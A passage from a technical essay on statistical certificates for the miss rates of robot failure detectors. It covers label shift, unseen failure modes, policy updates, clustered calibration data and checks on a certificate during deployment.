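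Usually nobody knows the weights. Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, estimate them from unlabeled deployment data. Translated to failure modes, a classifier guesses the mode of each failure. Its confusion matrix C records how often it guesses mode i for a failure of mode j on the calibration data, and the vector q records how often it guesses each mode in deployment. The weights w then solve the linear equations

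C · w = q.

Si and colleagues put Clopper-Pearson intervals around every entry of C and q and carry the uncertainty through each step of the solution, so the guarantee accounts for errors in the weights. They require that failures within a mode look the same in calibration and deployment, that every deployment mode also occur in calibration, and that C be invertible, meaning that the guesses distinguish the modes.

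These requirements are hard to meet with a few dozen robot failures. Ten modes require 110 intervals. If δ = 0.05 is split evenly among them, an entry of C that never occurs in 100 failures could still be as high as 8%, although the average entry is 1%. The classifier also has to recognize the modes. On the real arm, VLA-TuG's mode predictor was right 54% of the time on tasks it had seen and 22% on new ones, where random guessing would score 20%. Its predictions on new tasks therefore give almost no information about the mix of modes.

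Reweighting is most useful when the team can predict the mix without observing deployment, for example from a list of the tasks a customer has ordered. If the team labels deployment failures to estimate the mix, it also has the detector's scores on those failures and can calibrate on them directly. Wrong weights can do harm. Barber and colleagues note that when nothing has shifted, reweighting with estimated likelihood ratios offers no guarantee, while their own fixed weights keep the usual guarantee.

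### Modes that never occurred in calibration

Suppose a share w of deployment failures belongs to a mode that the calibration source never produces, and the rest follow the calibration distribution. If the detector misses every failure of the new mode, its miss rate is at most

(1 − w) · α + w.

For α = 5%, the bound on the miss rate is 9.8% when 5% of failures are new, 14.5% when 10% are, and 24% when 20% are. The bound counts every new failure as missed, though the detector may well catch some of them. A score based on how unfamiliar the images are, like one of FIPER's two scores, may be higher for new failures. But without labeled examples of them, the team can't count on that.

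The certificate remains valid even if the labeled set misses a rare failure mode from the same source. A mode that makes up 1% of failures is absent from a set of 59 about 55% of the time, but the proof does not depend on which modes the sample contains. The certificate's 5% risk of error already includes the chance of drawing an unrepresentative set. The formula above applies only when deployment produces failures that the calibration setup could not have produced, such as a robot dropping glasses after calibration with wooden blocks.

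Rare modes matter for per-mode certificates and for reweighting, since neither can handle a mode with no examples. The Good-Turing estimate of the total share of unseen modes is the fraction of observed failures whose mode has appeared exactly once. If three of 60 failures are each the only example of their mode, about 5% of future failures from the same source should belong to modes not yet seen. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) build on this estimate in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, which covers classifiers that output a list of possible labels. They prove that if the list can contain only labels already seen, its chance of including the right one can fall by as much as the probability of a new label.

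The Good-Turing estimate assumes that new failures come from the same distribution as the observed ones, so it can't predict how often unseen failure modes will occur in a new environment. No mode occurred exactly once among the 254 real-arm failures, so the estimate is zero. But about 14% of the same policy's failures on LIBERO-X belonged to modes that never occurred on the arm, mostly placing an object at the wrong destination.

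The team can estimate w only by looking at deployment failures. If none of the first 30 belongs to a new mode, the exact 95% upper limit on w is 9.5%. Together with a certificate that the miss rate on the other modes is at most 5%, this limits the overall miss rate to 14%. The confidence in that limit is 90%, because each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong and those chances add up.

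### Updated policies and new tasks

Retraining the policy can invalidate the certificate in two ways. Many detectors read the policy's internal activations, which change when its weights change, so the same mistake may get a different score. An update also changes which failures remain. Suppose a detector misses 1% of failed grasps and 10% of all other failures on the real arm (invented rates again), for an overall miss rate of 4.9%. An update that removes nine out of ten failed grasps leaves mostly the failures that are harder to detect. The miss rate rises to 9.0%, which makes a 5% certificate false even though the detector hasn't changed. Silent failures still become slightly less common, falling from 3.1% to 2.8% of attempts.

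The remedy is to recalibrate on failures of the new policy. VLA-TuG trains in about seven seconds and its threshold search takes milliseconds, but running the robot takes much longer. In the example, the updated policy fails in 31% of attempts, so collecting 59 failures takes about 190 attempts. The team can't count old failures toward the 59 unless it has reason to think the new policy's failures are like them. A team that updates its policy weekly may never have a current certificate.

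New tasks change the objects, the instructions and the possible mistakes at once, and even VLA-TuG's cautious thresholds often failed to meet their targets on tasks absent from calibration. One response is to calibrate under conditions that resemble the expected changes. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to a robot's tasks, runs the policy again, and uses the resulting rollouts both to train the SAFE detector and to calibrate it. In tests with new objects, new tasks and changed lighting, the area under the detection curve rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for one policy on a real robot and from 0.55 to 0.67 for another.

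These gains do not restore a guarantee. Rajaprakash and colleagues say they do not assume the altered rollouts are exchangeable with the originals, and they set the threshold on successes, so the calibration concerns false alarms rather than misses. The results also leave some doubt about how useful the detector is. With the first policy on the real robot, SAFECAST had an F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, of 0.54. A detector that always predicts failure scored 0.73, because more than half of the rollouts failed.

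A team could adapt the idea to miss rates by certifying each altered condition separately, as it would each failure mode. This would require 59 failures per condition, and the result would cover any mix of the listed conditions but no others. Staged or simulated failures can replace real ones only if the detector gives them similar scores, and an engineer's staged failure may be more obvious than one the policy makes on its own. When an operator or the detector stops a rollout, nobody knows whether it would have failed, and excluding such rollouts can leave a calibration set made up largely of failures the detector missed.

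### Clustered failures

Calibration failures recorded in one session share a camera position, a set of objects and perhaps a worn gripper, so a detector that misses one of them is more likely to miss the others. Suppose a detector has a 5% miss rate and the correlation between misses within a session is ρ = 0.3. After one miss, the detector misses the next failure in the same session with probability 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about one in three.

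The correlation makes the observed miss rate vary more from one calibration set to another. For groups of m failures, it multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, since each failure is correlated with m − 1 others. Here m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, so the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 60 failures give about as much information as 60/3.7 = 16 independent ones. With no misses, 16 independent failures certify a miss rate of at most 17%, compared with 4.9% for 60.

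This conversion is only approximate when there are no misses. A standard model, the beta-binomial, gives each session its own miss rate. Under this model, a detector with a true miss rate of 5% catches all 60 failures with probability 27%, compared with 4.6% if the failures were independent. A team that ignored the clusters would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of certifying a detector just above the 5% target. If it accounted for them, the team could certify only a miss rate of at most 11% from 60 failures with no misses. Clustering also weakens the average guarantee. If all ten failures in each session had identical scores, a threshold set at the lowest of the 60 scores would miss a failure from a seventh session with probability 1/7, not 1/61.

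Whether a group counts as a cluster depends on the claim. The 254 real-arm failures come from eight tasks, with about 50 attempts at each. A claim about those eight tasks, in the same proportions, needs no discount for failures that share a task, but a claim about new tasks of the same general kind does, because the eight tasks are a small sample. With the same correlation of ρ = 0.3, the 254 failures would count as only about 25 independent ones. More attempts at the same tasks would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, which is 27 here.

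Few teams can estimate ρ reliably, because that takes many clusters. A better approach is to avoid clustering by moving the camera, changing the objects and spreading the attempts over many days. Keeping one example from each cluster, as Luo and colleagues did with driving scenes, would also work, but would leave only six failures from the six sessions.

### Guarantees that allow for a limited shift

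A team can avoid modeling the change by assuming it is no larger than some distance d and subtracting d from the target miss rate. To promise a miss rate of 10% when deployment may raise it by up to four percentage points, the team calibrates for 6%, which takes 49 failures instead of 29. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) confirms that the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions bounds how much the miss rate can rise, but calls it impractical to estimate that distance without knowing the distributions' densities.

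The miss rate at a single threshold h is the share of failures that score below h, so a shift can't raise it by more than the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of labeled and deployment failures. This gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is never larger than the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses it to get generally tighter bounds for conformal prediction, including in a case where total variation bounds could not guarantee 90% coverage at any setting.

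A few dozen failures are too few to estimate the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between calibration and deployment scores precisely. Even if the calibration distribution were known exactly, 30 deployment failures would leave an uncertainty of about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the detector catches all 30, the exact binomial bound on its miss rate is 9.5%, so those failures are better used to bound the miss rate directly. Guarantees that assume a limit on the shift are useful when that limit comes from another source, such as repeated tests of how much the scores move from one site to another.

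Barber and colleagues offer a version for gradual drift. The user gives each calibration example a weight, which must not depend on the data and is usually smaller for older examples. The loss of coverage is at most proportional to the weighted average distance between the calibration examples and the new one. Suppose the distribution of failure scores drifts by 0.1 percentage points, in total variation distance, with each new failure. With 100 equally weighted failures, the bound on the loss is ten points. If each failure has a weight 4% lower than the next newer one, the bound drops to 4.5 points, but the 100 failures count as only about 24 in the ranking. The bound is only as reliable as the guess about the drift, and the guarantee holds on average, so it is not a certificate.

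### Checking a certificate in use

Failures seen in deployment can test the certificate. If the detector misses three of the first ten, the certificate is in serious doubt, because a detector with a 5% miss rate would miss three or more only 1.2% of the time. Smaller increases in the miss rate are much harder to see. The table shows how often this check would reveal that the miss rate has risen above 5%.

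| Deployment failures | Misses that count as a warning | False warning at a 5% miss rate | Warning at 10% | Warning at 20% | Warning at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 1.2% | 7% | 32% | 62% |
| 30 | 5 or more | 1.6% | 18% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 11 or more | 1.2% | 42% | 99% | over 99% |

The check detects a doubling of the miss rate only 7% of the time after ten failures, and less than half the time even after 100.

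An operator who wants to check after every failure can run the sequential test in reverse. The test multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.05 = 4 after each miss and by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 after each detected failure, where 20% is a guess at the miss rate after a harmful shift. Three misses among the first nine failures bring the evidence to 23. The operator should then withdraw the certificate, because 23 is above the limit of 20 that keeps the risk of a false warning at 5%.

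The counts are only meaningful if the team finds the silent failures, so a person or a video model has to check the outcomes of all rollouts without alarms, or of a random sample. The team must also count the failures that the detector caught. This is difficult when an alarm stops the robot, because some of the stopped attempts would have succeeded. Where it is safe, the team can log alarms for a while without acting on them.

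Tallying failure modes can give an earlier warning than counting misses. None of the 254 failures on the real arm was a wrong-destination failure, so the 95% upper limit on that mode's share is 1.2%. At that share, the probability of two or more among the first ten deployment failures is about 0.6%. Two such failures would therefore be stronger evidence than three misses that the source of failures had changed, even if the detector caught both.
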